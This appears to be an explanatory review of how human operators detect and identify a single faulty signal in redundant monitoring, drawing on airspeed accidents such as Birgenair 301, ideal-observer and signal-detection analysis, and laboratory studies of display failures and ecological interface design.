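# Human detection of a single faulty signal in redundant automated monitoring

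## What redundant monitoring asks of a human operator

Redundant monitoring means measuring one quantity several times, through separate equipment, so that a fault in one measurement shows up as a disagreement with the others. Airliners measure airspeed this way, and power stations and chemical plants do the same for important temperatures and pressures. Automatic equipment resolves some of the disagreements. A human operator handles the rest, and must notice that something is wrong, work out which reading to distrust, and then act, often with no experience of the fault outside a training simulator.

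On the night of 6 February 1996, a Boeing 757 of the Turkish charter airline Birgenair took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic. The cockpit transcript in *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, by the Dominican accident board JIAA, records the captain saying just after the 80-knot check that his airspeed indicator was not working. The first officer's indicator was working. Nine seconds later they reached the speed after which crews no longer abandon a takeoff, and the captain continued while the first officer called out the speeds. Soon after liftoff the captain's display began to show a speed, and he said, "It began to operate." About a minute later he had the autopilot on, holding a climb speed based on airspeed data from the same source as his display.

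At 5,344 feet, the captain's airspeed display showed 327 knots. The first officer reported that his showed 200 and was falling. "Both of them are wrong, what can we do?" the captain asked. Investigators later concluded that only the captain's was wrong. The stall warning began a minute after his question, and about a minute and a half later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

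### Three channels for one airspeed

*Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains that an aircraft calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, catches the pressure of the oncoming air. A static port, a hole in the side of the fuselage, senses the pressure of the surrounding air without the effect of motion. The difference between the two pressures grows with speed. At low speeds, the airspeed V is approximately √(2(p_t − p_s)/ρ), where p_t is the pitot pressure, p_s the static pressure and ρ the density of air at sea level. An air data computer does this calculation, with corrections, and sends the result to a display.

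A channel is one complete path from a sensor to what the operator sees, and a system is redundant when two or more channels measure the same quantity. The 757 had three airspeed channels. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the American accident investigators, the captain's and first officer's displays each had their own computer, fed by separate probes and ports. A standby display, in clear view to the right of the captain's instruments, ran directly on air pressure from a third set of probes and ports.

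If mud seals the captain's probe on the ground, which is roughly what the investigators think a nesting insect did, the pressure inside stays at its sea-level value of about 1,013 hectopascals. The static pressure on the runway is the same, so the difference is zero and the display shows no airspeed. As the aircraft climbs, the static pressure falls and the difference grows, so the display shows a speed that depends only on height. In a standard atmosphere, the static pressure at 5,344 feet is about 832 hectopascals. The difference of 181 hectopascals corresponds to roughly 324 knots, and the Birgenair flight recorder registered 327.

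Each pilot also had a switch that fed his display from the other pilot's computer. The captain never used his, though it would have removed the false reading. Channels and displays need separate names because, once a pilot has used the switch, one channel feeds both main displays, and their agreement is no longer evidence that either is right.

With three or more channels, designers can leave the comparison to a voting rule, which accepts the majority reading and discards the outlier. This works as long as the channels fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several channels wrong at once. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe several cases in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*. Maintenance workers left tape over the static ports of an Aeroperu 757 in 1996. On an Airbus A320 in 2008, two of the three vanes that measure the wing's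 angle to the airflow froze in the same position, so the voting rule rejected the correct third vane, and the aircraft stalled. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), reserves the word "redundancy" for independent means of doing a job and treats failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. How much an observer can learn from a disagreement therefore has to be calculated from how often channels fail alone and how often they fail together.

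### Detection, identification and response

The operator must notice that something is wrong (detection), work out which channel is wrong (identification), and act on it (response). Two displays are enough for detection. If one reads 327 knots and the other 200, at least one is false, but the operator can't tell which from the pair alone. Identification requires a third channel or an indirect cue, which is evidence about the same quantity from another source. The Birgenair crew had a standby airspeed indicator as a third channel and, as an indirect cue, a displayed ground speed of around 212 knots, which came from inertial sensors and did not depend on the probes. With light winds, that ground speed fits an airspeed of 200 knots far better than 327.

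The pilots had detected the fault and identified the channel within about six seconds on the runway, but they dropped that conclusion when the display came back. In the climb they had to diagnose the fault again, with little help from the aircraft. A computer compared the two pilots' airspeeds and, when they differed by 10 knots for five seconds, displayed two advisory messages, "MACH/SPD TRIM" and "RUDDER RATIO". The manual classed the first as for awareness only and did not explain that the two together pointed to an airspeed error. The crew therefore learned only that something was odd, although the computer had detected a specific disagreement.

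Seconds later the captain said "Alternate is correct" and the first officer agreed. JIAA takes this to mean the standby display, although the preceding paragraph of its report says nobody mentioned that display. If that is what he meant, both pilots recognized a good source but did not fly by it.

The crew of a 757 leaving Accra in January 2009 got further through the three tasks but still ran into trouble. According to AAIB (2009), the British investigators' report, the commander saw before 80 knots that his display had failed. An engineer on board, who had encountered a bug in another aircraft's left probe some months earlier, traced the warnings to the left air data computer. The commander switched to the alternate source and believed that he had isolated the fault, but the switch changed only his display. The flight management computers kept using the left channel because nothing had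 marked it as failed. When a mode that depended on those computers became active at 31,600 feet, the autopilot raised the nose to correct an overspeed that did not exist. The co-pilot pushed the control column forward. The commander saw it move and thought an automatic stick pusher was responsible, but the 757 does not have one. At one point the aircraft was descending at 6,919 feet per minute. The crew recovered and landed back at Accra.

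Other crews have identified a faulty signal but not responded to it. On an Icelandair 757, the captain's airspeed disagreed with the other two, and the pilots suspected the left computer, but the NTSB reports that they did not use the source switch because no failure flag had appeared on the display. Crews can also identify the wrong signal. Etherington and colleagues describe a corporate jet in 1991 whose captain's display had misbehaved on the previous flight. When the two displays disagreed on the next flight, the crew blamed the captain's again. This time the first officer's was false, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered it.

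The tasks need not come in strict order. A crew that cannot tell which display is right can fly safely at a known nose attitude and engine power while they work it out. JIAA found such settings in Birgenair's operations manual, though NTSB wrote in its letter, while the inquiry was still open, that the manual had no procedure for unreliable airspeed. Some crews handle the fault well. In 2016 a Boeing 737 descending towards Liverpool showed false speed and height on one of its two display systems. The crew worked through the checklist for that condition and landed without further incident, according to AAIB.

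Where a design relies on the crew, FAA certification guidance asks the manufacturer to verify separately that the indication will appear, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act on it successfully and in time. The guidance also states that assigning a probability to crew error is not currently feasible. If the indication seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the corrective action. A safety case can therefore limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion per flight hour while still relying at one point on a human action that has no assigned probability.

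### How a reading goes wrong

The difficulty of the first two tasks depends a good deal on the form of the fault. A dead display shows at a glance that there is a fault and where it is. A frozen display holds its last value, which may well be correct in steady conditions, so the fault stays hidden until the quantity should change. The vanes on the A320 froze at altitude and caused harm during the descent, when the crew set out to observe the stall protection system.

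A sudden jump attracts attention, and an operator who sees it happen has a strong clue about which channel is faulty. A slow drift is harder to notice because there is no abrupt change to see. A plausible wrong value is the hardest to detect because nothing on the display looks wrong. Etherington and colleagues point out that when ice or dirt corrupts a sensor, the computers downstream may continue to process its output as valid and present it that way to the pilot. A fault that sets off no alarm and leaves a plausible reading is called a silent fault.

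One blockage can take several of these forms in turn. When the Accra aircraft lifted its nose to take off, the blocked channel showed 70 knots while the ground speed was 155 knots. Higher up, it showed too high a speed. In between, it must have shown the correct speed, and a crew comparing displays at that moment would have seen them agree.

Automation can also make the working channel look faulty. At Puerto Plata, the autopilot raised the nose to reduce a falsely high airspeed reading, and the true airspeed fell. The alarming trend therefore appeared on the first officer's display, which was working.

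Such moments can cause startle or surprise. Startle is the fast bodily stress response to a sudden or threatening event, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the response to information that does not fit what one expected, and it can build slowly without an alarm. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 757-28A (WL) G-OOBA, Friday 14 September 2018*, an airspeed failure during takeoff "completely surprised" the pilots, and the disagreeing displays and messages did not help them diagnose it.

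### From controlling to watching

Part of the difficulty comes from the tasks that automation leaves to human operators. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was the first full account of this problem, and it dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

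People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that the computer has the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

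Taking over is no easier, because manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both fade without use. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching must act quickly without that feel, when something is already wrong. Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a developing failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The Birgenair autopilot did something similar, but the error it was correcting was not real.

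Her paper argues from other people's experiments, and its strongest claim, that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible, goes beyond what a few vigilance studies can support. Redundant displays also differ from a single source on which nothing happens, because a disagreement can stay on the panel for minutes and a comparator can call attention to it. After the accident, Boeing added an "IAS DISAGREE" caution (IAS is indicated airspeed) and a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The caution does much of the detection, but the crew must still work out which display is false, and it does not appear when a common cause moves both displays together.

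How well do people detect and identify a single faulty signal when the fault is rare and unexpected? Does the answer hold for people who oversee AI systems, where evidence of a mistake may arrive much sooner or later than in a cockpit, and where several signals may share one cause? The evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments, flight simulator studies, accident records, trials of remedies, and experiments in which people check AI's work.

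## What an ideal observer could infer when displays disagree

An ideal observer is an imaginary monitor who knows how noisy each channel is, how often it fails and how serious each kind of mistake is, and who draws every conclusion that probability theory allows. Nobody monitors like that, but the standard helps separate faults that a person overlooked from faults that no one could have found with the evidence on the panel. Most of the examples below use airspeed, with illustrative noise levels, fault rates and error severities.

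### How far apart two readings must be

If two airspeed channels each show the true speed plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of s√2, because the true speed cancels and the variances add. If s is 2 knots, this is about 2.8 knots. Healthy displays will therefore disagree by a few knots much of the time, so the observer needs a threshold below which to ignore the disagreement.

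Healthy channels differ by more than three standard deviations, or 8.5 knots, in 0.27% of comparisons. At that threshold, a computer that made one independent comparison a second would raise about ten false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 10 knots cuts this to one or two an hour. Requiring the disagreement to last five seconds, as the comparator on the Birgenair 757 did, removes almost all the rest.

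A higher threshold delays detection. If one channel drifts by r knots a minute, the average difference takes h/r minutes to reach a threshold of h knots. At a threshold of 8.5 knots, this takes 8.5 minutes for a drift of 1 knot a minute and 42.5 minutes for a drift of 0.2 knots a minute, although noise will usually push the difference over the threshold somewhat sooner. A 5-knot threshold would detect the faster drift in about five minutes, but healthy channels would cross it in nearly 8% of comparisons.

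Averaging is a better way to gain time. Averaging n independent comparisons divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 25 comparisons the three-sigma threshold falls to 1.7 knots, and the 1-knot drift reaches it in under two minutes. A computer can do this easily, but a person cannot. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of research on people who supervise automatic systems, Moray (1980) writes that people can generally hold no more than three items in mind while new ones keep replacing old ones. Averaging three comparisons lowers the threshold only to 4.9 knots.

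An alarm with a fixed threshold sounds when a drift reaches a set size, however fast it grows. People seem to behave differently. Moray describes an experiment in which the way a controlled system responded changed by 3%, 6% or 9% a second. At the fastest rate, a greater proportion of the change had taken place before people noticed it. Moray found this counter-intuitive and wondered whether they had mistaken the rapid build-up for a passing disturbance. A fixed delay in recognising the change would have the same effect, because a faster fault grows more during the delay.

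### Which display is wrong

If the left display shows 290 knots and the right shows 250, an observer can infer that there is a fault but not which channel has it, as at Puerto Plata. A left channel reading 40 knots high and a right channel reading 40 knots low would produce the same difference. If the two channels fail equally often, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and more precise readings from the same pair would not change that.

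A voting rule can use a third channel to break the tie, discarding the left display if the third channel shows 252 knots and the right display if it shows 291. Discarding the right display is correct if only the right channel has failed. It is wrong if one blockage has corrupted the other two channels, because the vote then rejects the correct reading, as happened with the frozen vanes on the A320.

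How far an observer should trust the majority depends on how often common-mode failures occur. Suppose each of three channels fails alone on 1 flight in 10,000, so a single fault occurs on about 3 flights in 10,000. Two independent faults would occur together on only about 3 flights in 100 million, and they would produce a false majority only if the two wrong readings happened to match. If a common cause also makes two channels wrong in the same way on 1 flight in 100,000, the majority is false in about 1 in 31 two-against-one splits. If that common cause occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, the proportion rises to 1 in 4. Etherington and colleagues point out that sensors that fail close together in time and under similar conditions are more likely to fail with the same value, which would produce a false majority. They also cite cases in which all three angle vanes failed with exactly the same value,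 so comparing the vanes could not reveal the fault.

An indirect cue can settle the matter if the fault has not touched it. Bayes' rule tells the observer how much the cue is worth:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. In steady flight, nose attitude and engine power together imply a speed, and Etherington and colleagues note that skilled pilots use them to judge which airspeed reading makes more sense.

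Suppose the estimated airspeed for this aircraft's weight, height and configuration is 245 knots, with a standard deviation of 15. If the left display is wrong, the true speed is about 250 knots and the estimate is off by 5 knots, or a third of a standard deviation. If the right display is wrong, the true speed is about 290 knots and the estimate is off by 45 knots, or three standard deviations. For normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio is exp[(3² − 0.33²)/2], or about 85. An observer who starts from even odds should therefore put the odds that the left display is wrong at about 85 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

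The prior can favor the wrong conclusion, as the previous flight's fault did for the corporate-jet crew of 1991. An observer who began with odds of 10 to 1 that the right display was faulty would still finish with odds of 8.5 to 1 that the left one was, so a misleading history does not justify ignoring evidence this strong. The calculation assumes that the cue is independent of both displays. A speed trend calculated from the left channel's data would agree with the left display whether or not that display was correct, and an observer who counted the trend as independent evidence would become more confident without gaining any new information.

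### Rare faults and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes an observer who must decide from uncertain evidence whether a fault is present. Reporting a real fault is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, and reporting a fault that does not exist is a false alarm. The theory separates differences in sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes faults from normal operation, from differences in the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault. In the two-channel example, averaging improved sensitivity, whereas lowering the threshold only moved the criterion, which reduced misses but increased false alarms.

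Sensitivity is usually measured by d′, the difference between the average evidence with a fault and without one, in standard deviations. An observer with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has an excellent d′ of about 4.65. But if a fault is present in only 1 of every 10,000 checks, nearly all of this observer's alarms are false. A million checks contain 100 faults, of which the observer reports 99. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

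A stricter criterion improves that share but causes more missed faults. In the table, d′ stays at 4.65 and only the criterion changes, again for a million checks containing 100 faults.

| False-alarm rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |

Which row is best depends on the base rate and the relative costs of errors. The ideal observer reports a fault when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds the prior odds against a fault, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss that costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the first row is almost optimal. An alarm that is false 99 times in 100 may therefore be well designed. Its user should treat it as a reason to look again, and a second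 look is very informative if its errors are independent of the first. After one positive result from the 99%-and-1% observer, the probability of a fault is about 1%. After two independent positive results it is about 50%, and after three it is 99%. Looking again at a display fed by the same blocked probe does not raise the probability in this way, because the errors are not independent.

People's criteria are harder to specify. Several studies that Moray reviews found that operators judge a situation abnormal when a reading's error and the rate at which the error is changing are each about one standard deviation from normal. If the two vary independently, about 10% of healthy readings would meet that test, and with a fault in 1 of 10,000 checks, no more than about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Moray did not think this threshold could be constant, and he called for a systematic study of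 how it changes with probability, payoff and instructions. He also reports listening experiments in which people's criteria approached the optimum over about ten hours. Operators do not get that sort of practice with rare faults, because a fault in every 10,000 checks would occur only about once a week, even with continuous monitoring at one check a minute.

### How often to look

So far the observer has been looking at the displays when the fault appears. Someone who looks every T seconds notices a lasting, visible fault after T/2 on average, because the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between looks. Irregular gaps lengthen the average delay, because more faults begin in the long gaps. A person who alternates gaps of 10 and 50 seconds looks as often as someone who looks every 30 seconds, but takes about 22 seconds on average to notice the fault instead of 15. If each look has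 only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, the average delay rises from T/2 to 1.5T.

Looking more often shortens the delay but takes attention from other work. Let each look cost c, let faults arrive at a rate λ, and let an undetected fault cost k for every hour it lasts. Looking every T hours then costs c/T an hour in attention and λkT/2 an hour in late detection. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c/λk)

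The best interval between looks thus grows with the square root of the time between faults. If a minute of undetected fault is as bad as having to look 1,000 times, and a fault occurs every 100 hours, the observer should look about every three and a half minutes. For a fault every 10,000 hours, the best interval is about 35 minutes, and for one every million hours, nearly six hours. A long gap between looks therefore does not prove complacency, an objection later raised against laboratory research on the subject.

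The square-root rule does not always apply. If rarer faults are proportionately more harmful, the two effects cancel and the best interval stays the same. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analyzes a flight simulation with one automated task among several, in which the optimal sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. The observer must also know λ, which is hard to estimate from experience. A pilot who has flown 10,000 hours without an airspeed fault can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 3,300 hours.

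The cost of looking at an instrument is largely the chance of missing something elsewhere. Moray develops this idea from a rule by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control. An observation loses value as it ages because the instrument may have moved. The supervisor should look again when the value of the information, minus the cost per unit time of getting it, is greatest. Baron and Kleinman, in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, also calculated how noise in the observations changes the best sampling period.

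*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) is the classic treatment of instruments that move continually. It starts from the sampling theorem of communication engineering, by which an observer can reconstruct a signal whose fastest component has a frequency of W cycles per second by sampling it 2W times a second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second therefore needs about one look a second, and a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.03 needs one about every 17 seconds.

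Most operators need to know only whether a reading is inside its limits, not to reconstruct the signal. For that purpose, Senders and colleagues proposed that the time of the next look should depend on the last reading. The observer looks again when the chance that the pointer has passed its limit reaches a tolerable value. Suppose an instrument has a limit two standard deviations above its mean, its readings lose their correlation with a time constant of one minute, and the observer tolerates a chance of about 0.1%. The next look can then wait 18 seconds if the last reading was at the mean, but only four seconds if it was halfway from the mean to the limit.

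Checking a display less often when its reading looks safe is efficient if the instrument works, but it can hide a fault. A display frozen near the middle of its range always looks safe, so the observer keeps checking it least often. The observer therefore has to compare it with another channel on a schedule that does not depend on the suspect reading.

In experiments, people followed the theory only roughly. Senders and colleagues filmed the eyes of people watching six dials and obtained good data from three observers. For each extra cycle per second of bandwidth, the observers looked at a dial 1.34 more times a second, compared with the 2 predicted by the theorem. They looked at slow dials more often than necessary and at fast dials less often than necessary. One suggested reason is that a person's memory of a slow dial may fade before the dial has moved much.

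*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the work with 86 people, modern eye-tracking and seven 90-second videos. Glances increased by only about 0.6 a second for each additional cycle per second. The 1966 figure of 1.34 is higher because it includes a correction for successive looks at the same dial, which a camera cannot tell apart. Without that correction, the 1966 figure is also about 0.6. The newer study also matched glances to pointer positions. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also attracted their eyes. Participants responded in time to only 31% of the threshold crossings on the slowest dial, against at least 47% on each of the others. A slow drift is hard for such an observer to catch, because for most of its course the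 pointer is neither near a limit nor moving fast.

An accident in the 1966 experiment more closely resembled an instrument failure. One observer's fastest dial received no signal, which the experimenters discovered only after recording her. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. This is only ten minutes of data from one person, but the pattern is reasonable if the task is to follow moving pointers, since a still pointer provides no new information. It is the wrong response for someone looking for faults, because stillness in the dial that should move fastest is strong evidence that its channel has failed. Moray feared a similar outcome for rare events in general. People who overestimate a small probability keep checking, but he saw a greater danger that they would come to treat it as zero and stop making checks that never find anything.

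### When the true explanation is missing

In all these calculations, Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the explanations the observer starts with. In a variant of the airspeed example, the left display shows 330 knots and the right one 300, while attitude and power still imply 245 with a standard deviation of 15. An observer who considers only single faults finds odds of about 11,000 to 1 that the left display is the wrong one. Those odds leave out the possibility that both displays are wrong, even though the right one is also nearly four standard deviations from the speed that attitude and power imply.

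Both displays could also be wrong, in which case the true speed might lie anywhere within a range of, say, 300 knots. The evidence favours a double fault over a fault in the left display alone by about 100 to 1. Even if a double fault is a hundred times rarer to begin with, the two explanations end up about equally likely, and the observer should stop trusting either display. If the observer had given the double fault a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised it, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

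People are prone to this kind of error. In the studies that Moray summarises, they considered too few hypotheses when several could account for the data, gave too much weight to early events in a series, and were reluctant to change their minds on later evidence. He suggested that people may gradually stop considering hypotheses that never prove useful, just as they stop looking where looking goes unrewarded, and that operators will keep considering a wide range only if they are trained to. Probability theory can show when every explanation on the list fits badly, but the operator has to find the missing one by reframing, which means replacing one account of the situation with another that fits the evidence.

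## Laboratory experiments in which one of several displays is wrong

The laboratory is the easiest place to test whether people can tell which of two disagreeing displays is wrong, because the experimenter chooses which display fails and when, and can make sure the screen shows the evidence needed to decide. *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005) reports two such experiments from the University of Illinois at Chicago.

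### The juice factory

Psychology students ran a simulated juice factory in which two input tanks, A and B, fed a mixing tank. On each trial the student typed how many gallons (zero to seven) to add from each input tank, then saw the new temperature of the mixture. The goal was to make 150 gallons as quickly as possible. The round ended in failure if the mixing tank overheated, so the student needed to know how hot the liquid in tanks A and B was before choosing the amounts.

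The screen showed all three temperatures in two ways. The upper half showed them by the colour of the liquid, in seven steps from deep blue to deep red, and the lower half showed them on three gauges with needles. Each student practised with only one of these displays until they had made 300 gallons. The experimenters then explained the other display and told the student to switch if either one gave trouble. Three rounds followed with both displays on the screen.

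Experiment 1 used a two-by-three design with 181 students. They practised with either colours or gauges, and then the colours failed, the gauges failed, or neither did. The fault began about halfway through every round. From then on, the faulty display showed the liquid in tanks A and B as cool, whatever its real temperature. The fault was silent because no alarm sounded and a cool reading was plausible.

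Students could identify the faulty display indirectly from the temperature of the mixing tank, because a mixture can't be hotter than the hottest liquid that went into it. If the colour steps are numbered from 1 (coldest) to 7 (hottest), and the mixing tank is at 4 while both input tanks appear to be at 2, adding their liquid should leave the mixture between 2 and 4. If it rises to 5, at least one input tank was hotter than 5, and the display that showed both at 2 is wrong. For an ideal observer, one such trial would be nearly conclusive. The fault affected only the readings for tanks A and B, so even a student who never looked at the other display could see supposedly cool liquid heat the mixing tank.

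Few students made use of this. The table gives the percentage who completed each round.

| Practised with | What failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Colours | Neither | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Gauges | Neither | 66% | 62% | 69% |

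In the first round, only 6% of the students who had practised with colours succeeded when the colours failed, against 60% when the gauges failed. Among those who had practised with gauges, 23% succeeded when the gauges failed and 70% when the colours failed. Losing the unpractised display made no significant difference to either group's success rate. Because losing a display harmed only the students who had practised with it, a difference in readability alone can't explain the result. About a third of the students failed the first round even with every instrument working, so the fair baseline is a success rate of about two-thirds.

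By the third round, students had completed about 93 trials on average and had learned after each round whether they had succeeded, but success had risen only to 36% in the colour group and 50% in the gauge group. The gauge group no longer differed statistically significantly from the comparison group, which had 70% success, but with 30 students in each group, this is weak evidence that it had fully recovered.

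In Experiment 2, Youmans and Ohlsson tested whether students took longer to make decisions after the fault, as they should if they had noticed something odd and were trying to work it out. They had 36 new students repeat the task, without the no-failure condition, and timed each response from when the new tank temperatures appeared. Average response times did not differ significantly between the three trials before the fault and the three after it in any group. Each group had only nine students, so a modest slowing could have gone undetected.

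Students who had practised with colours and then lost them did pour less juice, cutting their average input by about one gallon between the first and second rounds and by about another between the second and third. Pouring less postponed the overheating, but the students needed to change where they looked. They still based every trial on the same false temperatures, and with smaller inputs they needed more trials to reach 150 gallons.

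The 6% measures successful use of the backup display, which requires more than detecting the fault. To complete a round, a student had to notice the disagreement, decide which display was false, turn to the other one and read it well enough to keep the tank cool. A student who noticed the fault at once but handled the unfamiliar gauges badly would count as a failure. No group practised with one display and then worked with only the other, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss came from inexperience with the backup.

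### Pointing out the disagreement

One way to separate the parts is to detect the failure for the student. Youmans and Ohlsson (2006), in *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure*, trained 102 students on the colours and divided them into three groups of 34. One group had working displays throughout. In the second, the colours failed as before. In the third, the colours failed and the program stopped, drew arrows between the colours and the gauges, and displayed a warning of a potential mismatch in two places. The warning reappeared on every later trial with false colours.

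The warning didn't help. In the first round, 88% of the students with working displays succeeded, against 38% of those with an unannounced fault and 32% of those who were warned. In the third round, the figures were 88%, 53% and 32%. With groups of this size, the third-round difference between the warned and unwarned students could easily be chance. Both groups with faulty colours again reduced their inputs before the fault appeared in the round. Youmans and Ohlsson infer that students changed their strategy between rounds, after failing, and followed a crude rule of trying a weaker version of any action that caused trouble.

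They also think the warned students slowed down at first and later stopped reacting to the message. The statistics only partly support this, because the pattern of response times differed significantly between groups in just the second round. Still, missed detection alone does not easily explain the success rates. The warning indicated that the displays disagreed, as the "IAS DISAGREE" caution does for a crew, but students had to decide which one to believe. It did not remind them of the mixing tank, which would have shown them which display was right.

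Two intermediate experiments tried training. In one, students filled in a worksheet on how the input tanks affected the mixing tank, practised with an experimenter beside them and had more time on the simulation. In the other, they first had to troubleshoot a faulty factory and work out which display was wrong, a skill very close to the one they would need later. Both kinds of training improved performance a little in every condition, including those where the practised display kept working, but Youmans and Ohlsson report that students still rarely switched displays.

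The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three experiments used the same basic condition, in which students practised with colours and then met an unannounced colour fault. First-round success was 6% in the first experiment, 11% in the second and 38% in the one with the warnings. Students in the experiment with the warnings were also better at the task when nothing failed. None of these percentages can be assumed to hold in another setting.

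### Showing how the readings are related

The juice factory's screen showed everything a student needed, but the student had to connect the falsely cool input with the rising temperature of the mixture. Ecological interface design aims to show such connections on the display. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out the theory for complex industrial systems in *Ecological Interface Design*. Designers can supply procedures and special displays for the faults they foresee, but serious accidents often come from events that nobody foresaw. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore proposed showing operators the plant's constraints, which are the relations between variables that must hold while the plant works properly. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see that constraint may notice the fault even if no designer foresaw it.

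A water tank makes a simple example. If A is the area of the tank's base and h the water level, conservation of mass requires that

A × (rise in h per minute) = inflow − outflow

Suppose that the tank's base measures 2 square metres and that water enters and leaves at 10 litres a minute, so the level should stay constant. The level sensor then begins to drift upwards by 1 centimetre a minute, which would correspond to 20 extra litres a minute. If separate sensors measure the inflow and the outflow, the display shows the level rising while the two flows are equal. That is impossible, so the operator can see that something is wrong. This narrows the search but does not fully identify the fault, because an inflow sensor that read 20 litres a minute too low, or an unmeasured leak into the tank, would produce the same readings.

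The fault is harder to notice if the plant has no inflow sensor and a computer works out the inflow from the other two readings. The computer adds the false 20 litres to the outflow and displays an inflow of 30 litres a minute. All three numbers now agree, because the computer used the equation to produce one of them. The level sensor's error has spread to a second reading, and the operator sees what looks like a tank filling up. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) use a tank of this kind to explain the problem in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, a review for the US nuclear regulator. They add that operators learn to trust their instruments, so they are unlikely to suspect a sensor fault when the display makes sense without one.

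Reising and Sanderson tested fault diagnosis at the University of Illinois with a simulated pasteurizer. O'Hara and colleagues describe four groups of 11 students. Two groups used an ecological display and two used a conventional piping diagram with readings marked on it. For each type of display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with the missing values calculated. Faults occurred in the process or in a sensor on selected trials, and the students had to diagnose them.

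Diagnoses were best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors, and worst with the same display and the minimal set. Results with the piping diagrams fell in between. Only the group with the ecological display and all the sensors got more than half of its diagnoses right. With the minimal set, the difference between the ecological display and the piping diagram was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that missing sensors reduced performance more with the ecological display, but it doesn't show that this display became the worse choice.

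In the dissertation behind this work, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) found that when the ecological display relied on values calculated from distant sensors, students could still detect a fault and reason about it in general terms, but they diagnosed it less accurately. Neither display had an average advantage across diagnosis and control, and sensor failures did not worsen steady control with either.

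A graphic that combines many readings can also fail as a whole. O'Hara and colleagues discuss a display, tested by Moray and others, that represented a power station's steam cycle as a curve joining the values from 35 sensors. Overall, the display improved fault detection and diagnosis in tests with undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators. However, Moray noticed that the failure of a single sensor distorted the whole curve until it had no physical meaning. On separate gauges, the other 34 readings would have stayed usable. Two of the nine scenarios involved a bad sensor, but the researchers did not analyse them separately, so this concern is based on the display's appearance rather than measured performance.

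Experiments on noisy sensors have produced mixed results. In three studies by St-Cyr, two of them with Vicente, groups of 20 students controlled a simulation with two heated reservoirs. One display showed only the physical equipment, and another added graphics of the relations between variables. The third study is the most realistic, because it raised the noise on only some of the sensors. According to O'Hara and colleagues, performance fell with the relational graphics and stayed the same with the plain display. Students had been using the graphics to control the simulation and had to change strategy when noise distorted them. But Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, describes work from the same programme in which growing sensor faults had no significant effect on users of the ecological display, who did no worse than users of a conventional one.

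One remedy would be to mark calculated values on the screen so that operators know which readings share a sensor. A cockpit diagram tracing each display to its source would apply the same idea. When O'Hara and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no experiment testing whether marking the values helps.

### One false position in an air traffic display

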